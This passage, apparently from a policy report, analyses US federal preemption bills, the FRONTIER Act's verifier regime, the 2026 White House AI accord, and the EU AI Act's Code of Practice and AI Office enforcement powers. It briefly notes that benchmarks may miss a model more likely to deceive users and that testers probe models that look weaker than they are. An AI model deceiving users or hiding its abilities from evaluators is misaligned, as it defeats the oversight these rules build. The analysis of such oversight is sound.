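Later events suggest that federal pressure did not keep state laws aligned. Illinois added an annual audit to the text it borrowed from California and New York, and California then passed two laws on auditors. After Utah's experience, legislators also had little reason to expect that copying California would protect them from federal opposition.

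### Attempts in Congress

The Senate rejected the most sweeping proposal, a ten-year ban on state AI laws, by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. The White House tried again on 20 March 2026 with an outline for legislation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A machine-written summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) describes the outline as overriding state laws without creating a new regulator.

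In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose a three-year freeze, warning that technology companies would use it to challenge state measures in court.

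The chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supports a national rule, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence of what three laws that apply to a dozen or so frontier developers cost.

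Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Its override of state laws has no time limit. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows that the House sent the bill to two committees on 23 July.

Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Trahan outlined a new version on 19 November that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and Obernolte had not agreed to it by 1 December. Under this version, a federal 72-hour deadline for incident reports would replace California's 15-day deadline, while a stricter state audit requirement would remain in force. Judges or officials would still have to decide which of two differently designed audits was stricter.

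The old bill lapses when the new Congress meets in January, so Trahan will have to reintroduce hers. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. With at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, Democrats would need the votes of up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. At a debate on 1 December, Fiefia, Butler and the trade association's president, Matt Schruers, all doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law soon (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

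### The supervisor in the FRONTIER Act

The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), combines disclosure, private audits and direct supervision. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would write minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, receive incident reports and license private verifiers. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint this official, who would therefore have little independence from the president.

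The bill sorts frontier developers by revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. A large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending. A very large developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. Unlike the states' revenue test, this would cover heavily funded start-ups.

Every large developer would need an annual audit of whether it had followed its own framework. The audit clause closely follows the Illinois one but also gives the auditor access to staff and systems. One paragraph limits the under secretary to a copy of the report redacted by the developer, but another requires the developer to send the under secretary an unredacted copy of anything it redacts for publication, which would probably make the limit pointless.

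Very large developers would also have to retain a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards were good enough. The verifier would report at least every six months, sending the full report to the under secretary and the company at the same time. Within 14 days the company would have to say what it would do about the findings, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether that response was adequate. The under secretary could order an extra assessment at any time.

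The test is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. For example, a model might promise $100 billion in benefits and carry a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion in damage:

- Expected damage: 1% × $5 trillion = $50 billion.
- Expected benefit: $100 billion, so the model could pass.

Many people would consider that risk unacceptable, and the developer would have a strong incentive to overstate the benefits. But the bill would at least require the verifier to judge the developer's choices, which the Illinois auditor does not do.

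The company would still choose and pay its verifier. The bill counters this by letting the under secretary revoke the license of a verifier that loses its independence or approves inadequate safeguards. It would also make verifiers immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so a careless verifier would mainly risk losing its license.

Penalties would be much higher than in the states. Each day of a violation would carry a separate penalty of up to $1 million, so a developer that went 30 days without a required audit would risk $30 million, compared with $1 million in total for skipping the first audit in Illinois. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days.

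In exchange, the July text would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. "New" could mean any duty beyond the federal ones, or only duties that a state creates later. The first reading is more likely, because the bill bars enforcement as well as adoption, and Rep. Jay Obernolte's office described the aim as a uniform national standard.

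On that reading, the bill would cancel Illinois's audit requirement and most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. California would probably keep its whistleblower protections, and its lawsuit against OpenAI could continue because it relies on general laws. The emergency shutdown power that experts proposed to Newsom in November might survive because it falls outside the three areas, but mandatory verification would not. State attorneys general could choose to receive federal reports and sue under the federal law, but a federal lawsuit over the same violations would pause their suits.

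### What the six companies signed

OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026, according to Reuters. Later that month, on 29 September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump now prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". The accord's formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance presented the accord as an alternative to regulation.

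The accord fits on one page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. Each company commits to four things:

1. Internal controls that track each model's abilities and behavior, both in training and after release, for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and that stop it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes any problems.
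3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The company chooses the auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides for neither a government-appointed auditor nor a single method of testing. The auditor would check the company's own controls, so a weak control that worked as designed could pass. The accord names only the board committee as a recipient of the auditor's report, so officials and the public would have to rely on the company to share it.

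| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, very large developers | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the outsider | Developer | Developer, from licensed verifiers | Developer |
| What the outsider judges | Compliance with the law and the developer's framework | Whether safeguards are adequate | Whether the developer's controls work as intended |
| Who gets the full report | Developer | Developer and under secretary | Board committee |
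| What the public gets | Redacted report and summary | Redacted report and summary | No commitment to publish |
| Penalty for having no outsider | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to $1 million a day | None |

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and a company that broke it would face no penalty under it. State law could still penalize false claims about it. For example, a large developer that falsely claimed in public that an outsider had approved its controls against biological misuse could breach SB 53's ban on false statements about managing catastrophic risk. SB 53 would also require a developer to keep any of the accord's promises that it copied into its published framework.

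The accord also acknowledges that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. It could serve as a first draft of a federal law, or be used to argue that such a law is unnecessary.

### Carrying out the accord

On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" that also includes Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton formerly chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the audits of public companies, a much stricter system than the accord's. The force coordinates federal AI policy and must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The law firm adds that in June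 Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release, and it sees the accord as a turn towards lighter regulation.

Administration officials met the companies on 3 December and announced a timetable, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls and "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance.

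The auditors will start work up to a month before the minimum standards exist, and the signatories will write those standards themselves. No date has been announced for an auditor's first report. Clayton's report is due on 1 February 2027, the day after the deadline for the board committees to meet.

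## The EU AI Act: duties of model providers and the place of outside evaluators

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office directly supervises frontier developers. No American law in force gives a government body that role. The expectation that developers hire an auditor or let private experts test their models comes from a voluntary code of practice of July 2025, not from the Act itself. Most of the leading developers have signed the code.

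### Duties for every general-purpose model

The Act calls a company that develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the EU market the model's provider. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, every provider must:

- keep up-to-date documentation of how it trained and tested the model, including the results of its evaluations, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request
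- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used for training

Providers have to publish only the training summary. The Act excuses them from the first two duties if they release a model under an open-source license and publish its weights, unless the model is classified as having "systemic risk". Article 54 also requires providers based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

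### Extra duties for models with systemic risk

The EU AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable models. The risk must be able to significantly affect the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Unlike the states' definitions of catastrophic risk, the EU's sets no minimum number of casualties or amount of monetary damage.

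*Article 55*, reproduced on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, lists four additional duties. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

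The EU AI Act's duty to mitigate risk is stricter than anything in the enacted state laws, which a developer can satisfy with a weak framework. Because providers in the EU have to reduce the risk, the AI Office can judge whether their safeguards are good enough, as SB 1047's auditors would have had to.

Article 55 does not specify who does the testing. Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to adversarial testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". This wording covers a provider that does all its testing in-house. Recitals also impose no duties of their own, though they help courts interpret a law.

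### How a model enters the class

Under Article 51, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 51*, a general-purpose AI model is classified as having systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when training used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts.

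The Commission's power to designate models partly addresses Newsom's objection to SB 1047 about small, specialized models. If a model trained with a tenth of the threshold compute proved unusually good at writing malware, the Commission could add it to the class. But the model would first have to count as general-purpose, so a narrow protein-design tool might still fall outside it.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains that the deadline is early because training such a model takes a lot of planning and the company allocates the computing power in advance. A developer that commits in January to a training run that will pass 10^25 operations in May should therefore notify the Commission in January. None of the three state laws gives officials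 advance notice of a particular model.

The provider can argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a summary by lawyers on Technology's Legal Edge, the argument must rest on what the model can do. If the Commission rejects it, the model remains classified as a systemic-risk model. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models, so outsiders should be able to see which companies have the extra duties.

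A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider too. The European Commission's guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than one-third of the compute used to train the original model. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission's *General FAQ* says that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter thought the compute threshold was already becoming too low. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they wrote that they had assumed the rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, but that hundreds of models might exceed the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold, find a quick way to handle objections, or consider capabilities as well as compute. A supervisor following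 that many models would have less time for the few that matter most.

### Why the Commission became the supervisor

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 regulated AI systems by their use, such as screening job applicants, and had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added such rules over the next two and a half years, but disagreed about who should supervise and what role outside evaluators should have.

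| Proposal | Supervisor | Role for outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Council of the EU, December 2022 | National authorities | None; providers would assess themselves |
| European Parliament, June 2023 | National authorities, coordinated by a new EU office | Independent experts, as one suggested way of assessing a model |
| Spanish presidency of the Council, drafts of autumn 2023, as the press reported them | An AI office at EU level | Vetted outside testers and independent auditors for the most powerful or widely used models |
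| France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Codes of conduct, with no penalties at first | None required |
| Final Act, 2024 | The Commission, through its AI Office | No duty on providers; independent experts advise the AI Office |

Spain wrote its drafts as chair of the Council, which represents the member states' governments and changes its chair every six months. Three of the largest member states then objected to binding rules for models. France and Germany each had a young developer to protect, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha respectively. In December 2023, the negotiators agreed to binding duties for providers of the most capable models, as Parliament wanted, but let providers use a code of practice to show that they met them. They dropped the requirement for outside testers and auditors. Independent experts kept a role on the regulator's side, in the scientific panel that can warn the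 AI Office about a model.

Legislators chose the Commission as supervisor to make the best use of centralized expertise, according to recital 162. The argument is sound for this market, where a few companies, mostly American, sell the same models in all 27 member states and few people can test a frontier model. Separate national supervisors would each have needed their own experts and might have reached different conclusions about the same model. Christoph points to the EU's data protection law, which 27 national authorities, some of them short of staff, have enforced slowly and inconsistently.

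Central supervision leaves enforcement less insulated from politics than it would be under an independent regulator, because the Commission also negotiates trade agreements and promotes Europe's AI industry. If it decided to be lenient with an American developer during a trade dispute, no national authority could enforce these duties instead.

The Act does use private assessors elsewhere. Organizations called notified bodies, which member states approve and monitor, check some high-risk systems before they go on sale. They mainly check some biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices. Providers of most other high-risk systems, including those for hiring and credit scoring, assess their own systems.

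This arrangement would have worked badly for frontier models. A notified body checks a product with a stated purpose against a technical standard, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose, and in 2023 there was no standard for deciding whether one was safe. A certificate would also have become outdated quickly, because providers keep modifying their models after release.

These are reasons against certification before sale, but not against a yearly audit. The EU already had an example in its Digital Services Act of 2022, which requires the largest online platforms to pay for an independent audit every year and has the Commission supervise them directly. Legislators could have copied that combination for AI models, and the Spanish drafts moved in that direction.

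### The Code of Practice

Article 56 tells the AI Office to encourage codes of practice that explain how providers can meet their duties. The deadline was 2 May 2025, but the Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July, ten weeks late. The code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers, and one on safety and security for providers of models with systemic risk. Independent experts appointed by the Commission, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the writing of the safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*).

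Signatories of that chapter must write a safety framework and send it to the AI Office without redactions. They must assess four named risks for each model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation of people. The state laws' definitions of catastrophic risk do not mention such manipulation. Signatories may release a model only if they find its risks acceptable, with a safety margin, under criteria they have set and justified. For each model, they must explain this decision in a report, which they normally send to the AI Office by the day of release. They do not need the AI Office's approval before release.

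### What the Code requires of outside evaluators

Before release, signatories must have qualified, independent outside evaluators test the model, in addition to their own staff. The evaluators need expertise in the risk in question and experience of testing models, and they must be able to keep secrets. They also need adequate resources, which Samwald and colleagues describe unusually concretely:

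- **Access.** Where appropriate, this includes the model's internal signals, its written reasoning, and a version with the fewest safeguards. A model that refuses every question about viruses reveals little about what it knows.
- **Information.** Evaluators should get the relevant specifications, training data and past test results.
- **Time.** At least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.
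- **Support.** Signatories must provide enough computing power and engineering help to find bugs that make a model look weaker than it is.

An independent evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. This does not clearly rule out a fee from the company. An evaluator that got most of its income from one developer would surely be dependent on it, but one with ten clients might not be. The signatory chooses the evaluator and must explain the choice to the AI Office.

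Outside scrutiny continues after release, when signatories must give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to a version with minimal safeguards. Signatories may not train the model on these tests without permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules. They can normally delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days. These rules give researchers who find a flaw some protection, which SB 53 does not give them.

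The provider's report to the AI Office must include any available reports from the outside evaluators, subject to confidentiality, and describe the access and resources they had. Evaluators can instead send that description to the AI Office themselves. California's legislators cut a similar requirement to disclose evaluators' access from SB 53. The AI Office also gets at least five random samples of the model's behavior from each relevant test and can ask for more.

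An outside evaluator cannot approve a model or stop its release. A favorable evaluation does not bind the AI Office, which can still investigate the model. After an unfavorable one, the company still decides whether to release the model unless the AI Office intervenes. In June 2024, the Assembly committee in California would have given auditors much more authority by requiring developers to obtain a certificate before releasing a model.

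These evaluators do not audit the company either. Signatories themselves must review every year whether their framework is adequate and whether they have followed it. Outside auditors appear only as one level of company oversight, "if available". Independent security reviews apply where the company's own expertise is inadequate. If a company's staff ignored its framework, probably only the AI Office or an employee would expose it.

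### The two exceptions

A signatory can release a model without outside testing if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model or if the signatory has failed to find a qualified evaluator.

A signatory can use the reference model exception only if it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and have no known feature that would materially increase the risk. Because the signatory needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, including its weights, it will usually compare the new model with one of its own.

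*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, calls this clause "pretty broad ranging" and gives the example of Anthropic training its Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together. If the company can show that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it can spend most of its effort on Opus. That is a sensible use of scarce evaluators. A new flagship model would rarely qualify, because it normally beats its predecessor on benchmarks.

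The weakness is that a model can serve as a reference without ever having been tested by an outsider. It qualifies if there are no reasonable grounds for thinking its risks unacceptable and it either was on the market before 10 July 2025 or has been through the Code's full risk assessment. A company could release a model in May 2025 without outside testing, then use it a year later to exempt a new model with similar scores from outside evaluation. Benchmarks also measure ability better than behavior, so a new model that was more likely to deceive its users could match the old scores. The signatory would have to count that difference if it knew of it, but part of an outside evaluator's job is to find such differences.

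The other exception applies if a signatory searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. The search and the testing can take eight weeks together (20 business days each), so a company that starts late has a commercial reason to hope that nobody applies. The company also writes the call and judges the applicants. A small fee, classified work or a call issued in August could deter qualified evaluators, so a lack of applicants would be weak evidence that none exist.

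The main criticism of both exceptions is that the company with a product to launch decides whether they apply. But the company must justify its decision to the AI Office in the model report, with no redactions except for national security. The AI Office can compare the benchmark scores or read the public call, and challenge a weak justification. Without the exceptions, a shortage of evaluators could also delay a release, and developers might hire incompetent evaluators to meet a deadline.

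The reply is convincing about the shortage but less convincing about who decides. The AI Office receives the justification at about the time the model goes on sale, and sometimes up to 15 business days later, so a model can reach the public because of a wrong decision before an official can correct it. Requiring signatories to send the justification a few weeks before release would have fixed much of this problem with little added burden.

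### How the wording changed between drafts

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice went through three drafts before the final version. The first two, from late 2024, called for independent experts to assess risks and safeguards. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, had 16 commitments for providers of models with systemic risk. Under one of these, which dealt only with outside assessors, a provider would obtain independent external assessments of a model's systemic risk, including model evaluations, before releasing it, unless the model counted as sufficiently safe.

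The final version of the chapter has ten commitments and moves outside testing before release to an appendix, which signatories must still follow. The change from "assessments" to "evaluations" mattered more than this move. An assessor might have examined how the company concluded from its test results that a model was safe to release. Under the final text, an evaluator tests the model and its safeguards, and the company draws the conclusion.

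The exception for safer models seems to have become wider. The evaluator METR published a template for companies writing their frameworks. The version based on the third draft had the heading "safely derived models", which suggests a model made from another one, for example by compressing it. In the August update, METR (2025), the heading is "similarly safe or safer models". Under the final text, the new model need not be derived from its reference model.

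The chairs wrote that they had faced difficult trade-offs and "challenging legal constraints", but didn't link them to any particular clause. One clear constraint is that a code explaining Article 55 cannot add duties that the article doesn't contain, and the drafters had little more than the wording of recital 114 to support a requirement for outside tests. The code still goes further than the Act. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* welcomed it as an answer to longstanding concerns.

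### Who signed, and what they get for it

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, listed 21 companies as full signatories at the start of August 2026. Many are small firms that probably have no model with systemic risk, so the safety chapter matters mostly for the better-known companies.

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole Code | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and 14 others, including Aleph Alpha |
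| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Did not sign | Meta, which refused publicly in July 2025; DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either |

Signing the Code gives a provider a way to show that it complies with the Act. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this, and the Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. According to Christoph, the Commission also promises in its guidelines to trust signatories more, while other providers can expect more requests for information and more detailed ones. The Act also allows the Commission to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

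Samwald and colleagues state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Only a harmonised standard, a technical standard written by European standards bodies at the Commission's request, would create a legal presumption that the provider complies.

Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Code does go beyond the Act on outside evaluation, which no binding article mentions. But Meta still has the same duties under Article 55 and must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of meeting them. The Act does not require these to include outside testers, though the AI Office may still ask why Meta's own tests are as reliable as the outside tests its competitors have promised. Meta could not rely on the Code in its answer.

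## The EU AI Office's powers to demand information, test models and fine

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose AI models, test the models, tell providers to take them off the market, and fine providers without going to court first. Articles 88 to 94 and 101 of the AI Act set out these powers. Article 88 gives them to the Commission alone, which has the AI Office do the work. The Office is legally a function of the Commission, so the two names often mean the same thing in this part of the Act, though the Commission decides on fines.

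The Office cannot yet enforce the duties for every model. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If a company released one model in June 2025 and another in June 2026, the Office can act on the second now but will usually have to wait until August 2027 to act on the first.

### How a case can start

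The Office may monitor providers on its own initiative, including by checking whether signatories keep to the Code of Practice. Outsiders can also bring cases to it in several ways.

**Downstream providers**, companies that build someone else's model into their own product, can complain to the Office about the model's developer. Article 53 requires developers to explain their models' known limitations, so a Spanish firm that runs a customer service system on a large model could complain if the developer refused to do so. The firm must explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider, describe the facts and name the rules it thinks the developer broke. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, it sends a signed form by email, in any official EU language.

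A complaint does not oblige the Office to open a case. If a complaint leads the Commission to open formal proceedings, the Commission must let the complainant comment before closing them. Downstream providers are well placed to notice missing documentation but less likely to notice that a developer tested its model poorly for biological weapons risks. They also depend on the company they would be accusing.

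**Staff.** People who work with a model provider can report violations confidentially through a whistleblower tool that the Office launched when its powers began.

A member of the public, such as a university biologist who spots a missing test in a developer's report, can write to the AI Office but has no formal right to complain. The Office has a general complaints tool, but on its *AI Act complaints tool* page the European Commission tells people not to use it for infringements of Articles 53 to 55, which contain nearly all the duties of model providers.

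A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office and can send it a "qualified alert". Under RGPD's *Article 90*, the panel must have reason to suspect that a model either poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for classification as a systemic-risk model. At least a simple majority of members, 31 of the 60, must agree to the alert (Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*). The Office then has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to process it, and must either use its powers or close the alert (Springlex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025)).

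The panel can ask the Commission to request documents from a provider if it needs them for its work, so it is not limited to public information. This partly addresses the problem that outside experts would usually know too little to persuade 30 colleagues to raise the alarm.

### Requests for information

Article 91 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission to ask a provider for the documentation it must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and for any further information needed to assess whether it complies with the Act. For a model with systemic risk, this could include the logs of a biological test, because Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model properly. California and New York officials who receive confidential risk summaries cannot demand such logs under their states' frontier AI laws.

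Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information wanted, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Act sets no minimum time for a reply. A provider can ask for an extension before the deadline, and the Commission must consider whether the reasons are good enough and whether the delay would harm the investigation. A provider's lawyers may answer for it, but the provider remains responsible if the answer is wrong.

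Before sending a provider a written request, the Office may, but need not, hold a "structured dialogue", a formal conversation about the provider's compliance.

A provider can answer these requests only with what it has recorded or knows, and Articles 91 to 93 do not let officials interview its engineers or visit its offices. The Office may be able to spot a poorly designed test from the logs, but if the company never ran the test and believes in good faith that it did not need to, its answer may be complete and truthful and still leave out the danger.

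### Tests that the Commission runs itself

Article 92 lets the Office evaluate a model if the information it gathered under Article 91 is not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. In the second case the Office does not have to request documents first. In both cases it must consult the AI Board, but it does not need the Board's consent.

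The Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* says only that the Commission may request access through programming interfaces "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, eight days after the powers themselves. Under this regulation the access may include:

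- the model's weights and source code
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while testers interact with it
- every level of access that the provider gives its own employees

Access to the weights matters because testers could remove the model's refusals and find out how much information it can give about making a nerve agent, as someone who stole the weights could.

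The regulation also deals with ways a provider could obstruct a test it has allowed. A company might, for example, give testers an interface that answers one question a minute when they need to ask 50,000. The Commission can specify how fast the access must be and how many requests it must handle, and the provider may not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation.

The Commission may require the provider to turn off logging that would record what the testers do, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation. A provider that could read the questions might learn which weaknesses officials were looking for and fix only those. But companies also use logs to notice when someone is copying a model, so an attacker who broke into the testers' computers would have more time to work unnoticed if logging were off. Although the Commission must assess an outside expert's security before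 appointing them, the regulation does not set out in similar detail how the Commission's own staff should protect the weights.

### Who chooses the outside expert

The Commission may run an evaluation with its own staff or appoint independent experts to do it. To choose these experts, it can publish a call for applicants and keep a standing list of those it accepts, appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or use the EU's ordinary procurement rules.

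When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources shared with a provider, and any earlier appointments to do evaluations for the Commission. It must also consider the expert's contracts with the provider concerned or any other provider over at least the 12 months before the evaluation. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify the expert. A strict ban might have left the Commission with very few experts to appoint, since most organizations that can test a frontier model learned to do so by working with developers.

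| | Outside evaluator under the Code of Practice | Independent expert under Article 92 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | The provider | The Commission |
| When | Normally before release, and again afterward | When the Commission decides to evaluate the model |
| Ties to the provider | No financial, operational or management dependence | The Commission weighs shared ownership, staff and recent contracts |
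| Access | What is appropriate for the test | Up to everything the provider's employees can reach |
| Who decides what the results mean | The provider, which explains its decision to the Office | The Commission, which may then require changes |

A provider can submit reasoned objections to an expert but cannot veto the appointment. The Commission may end the appointment if the objections "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria. (The clause refers to objections under paragraph 4 of the article, but they are in paragraph 5.) The Commission may also end the appointment if a change in circumstances casts serious doubt on the expert's independence, or if the expert fails to protect confidential information.

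Having the Commission appoint the expert removes the incentive that weakens the audits in Illinois and the White House accord, where a firm that writes a harsh report may lose its client. The expert has nothing to gain from pleasing the provider, unless he or she hopes to work for it later. The 12-month rule covers only an expert's past, and the regulation does not stop an expert from taking a job with the provider soon after the evaluation. An expert who wants another appointment from the Commission may also have some reason to find what officials expect. The requirement to consider previous appointments may be meant to limit this.

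### Orders to fix, restrict or withdraw a model

If documents or tests reveal a problem, the Commission can "request" that the provider act. The word is misleading, because the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, it may ask a provider to:

1. take appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54
2. mitigate a risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level
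3. restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it

The first item omits Article 55, which contains the duty to mitigate systemic risks. So if a provider's own documents show that its safeguards against cyberattacks are poor, the Commission seems unable to order better ones until it has evaluated the model. In the meantime, it could fine the provider for breaching Article 55 or invite it to offer improvements. Legislators may reasonably have wanted officials to have test results before they ordered safety changes, but this requirement could add weeks or months when nobody disputes the facts.

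The third item has no such condition. On a literal reading, the Commission could ask a provider to withdraw a model without first testing it, provided that this was "necessary and appropriate", but could not ask for a better filter without a test. A court would probably not let the Commission use the stronger measure merely to avoid the condition on the weaker one.

The Office may hold another structured dialogue before it requests a measure. If, during this dialogue, a provider of a systemic-risk model offers to mitigate the risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds to act. Christoph compares this to the commitments procedure in EU competition law, in which a company changes its behavior and the case ends without a finding that it broke the law. Both sides save time, but outsiders may never learn how dangerous the model was before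 the changes. If the provider later breaks its commitments, the Commission may reopen the proceedings.

The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases, before opening formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. The Commission must first make a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act, based on evidence that is convincing on its face but not yet fully examined. The measures can include keeping a model off the market. No American frontier AI law now in force gives an official a comparable power, though California's experts proposed one in November.

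A provider would probably challenge the first interim order blocking a model's release. Articles 88 to 94 and 101 do not mention interim measures, but Articles 92 and 101 authorize the Commission to adopt rules on how it conducts evaluations and fine proceedings. A judge would have to decide whether a power to block a release is a procedural matter that such rules can cover. The Commission could argue that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model when necessary.

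Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights that companies have under the EU's law on market surveillance of products, unless the AI Act provides more specific ones. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces the recital that explains this. Under the product law, authorities must state the grounds for a decision and tell the company how it can appeal. Authorities must also give the company at least 10 working days to comment before they act, unless the matter is too urgent.

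### Fines

The European Commission's *Article 101* lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently:

- infringes the relevant provisions of the Act
- fails to comply with a request for information, or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer
- fails to take a measure that the Commission requested
- fails to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation

The maximum is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For two companies of different sizes:

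- **Turnover of €20 billion:** 3% × €20 billion = €600 million. This is more than €15 million, so the cap is €600 million.
- **Turnover of €300 million:** 3% × €300 million = €9 million. This is less than €15 million, so the cap is €15 million, or 5 percent of turnover.

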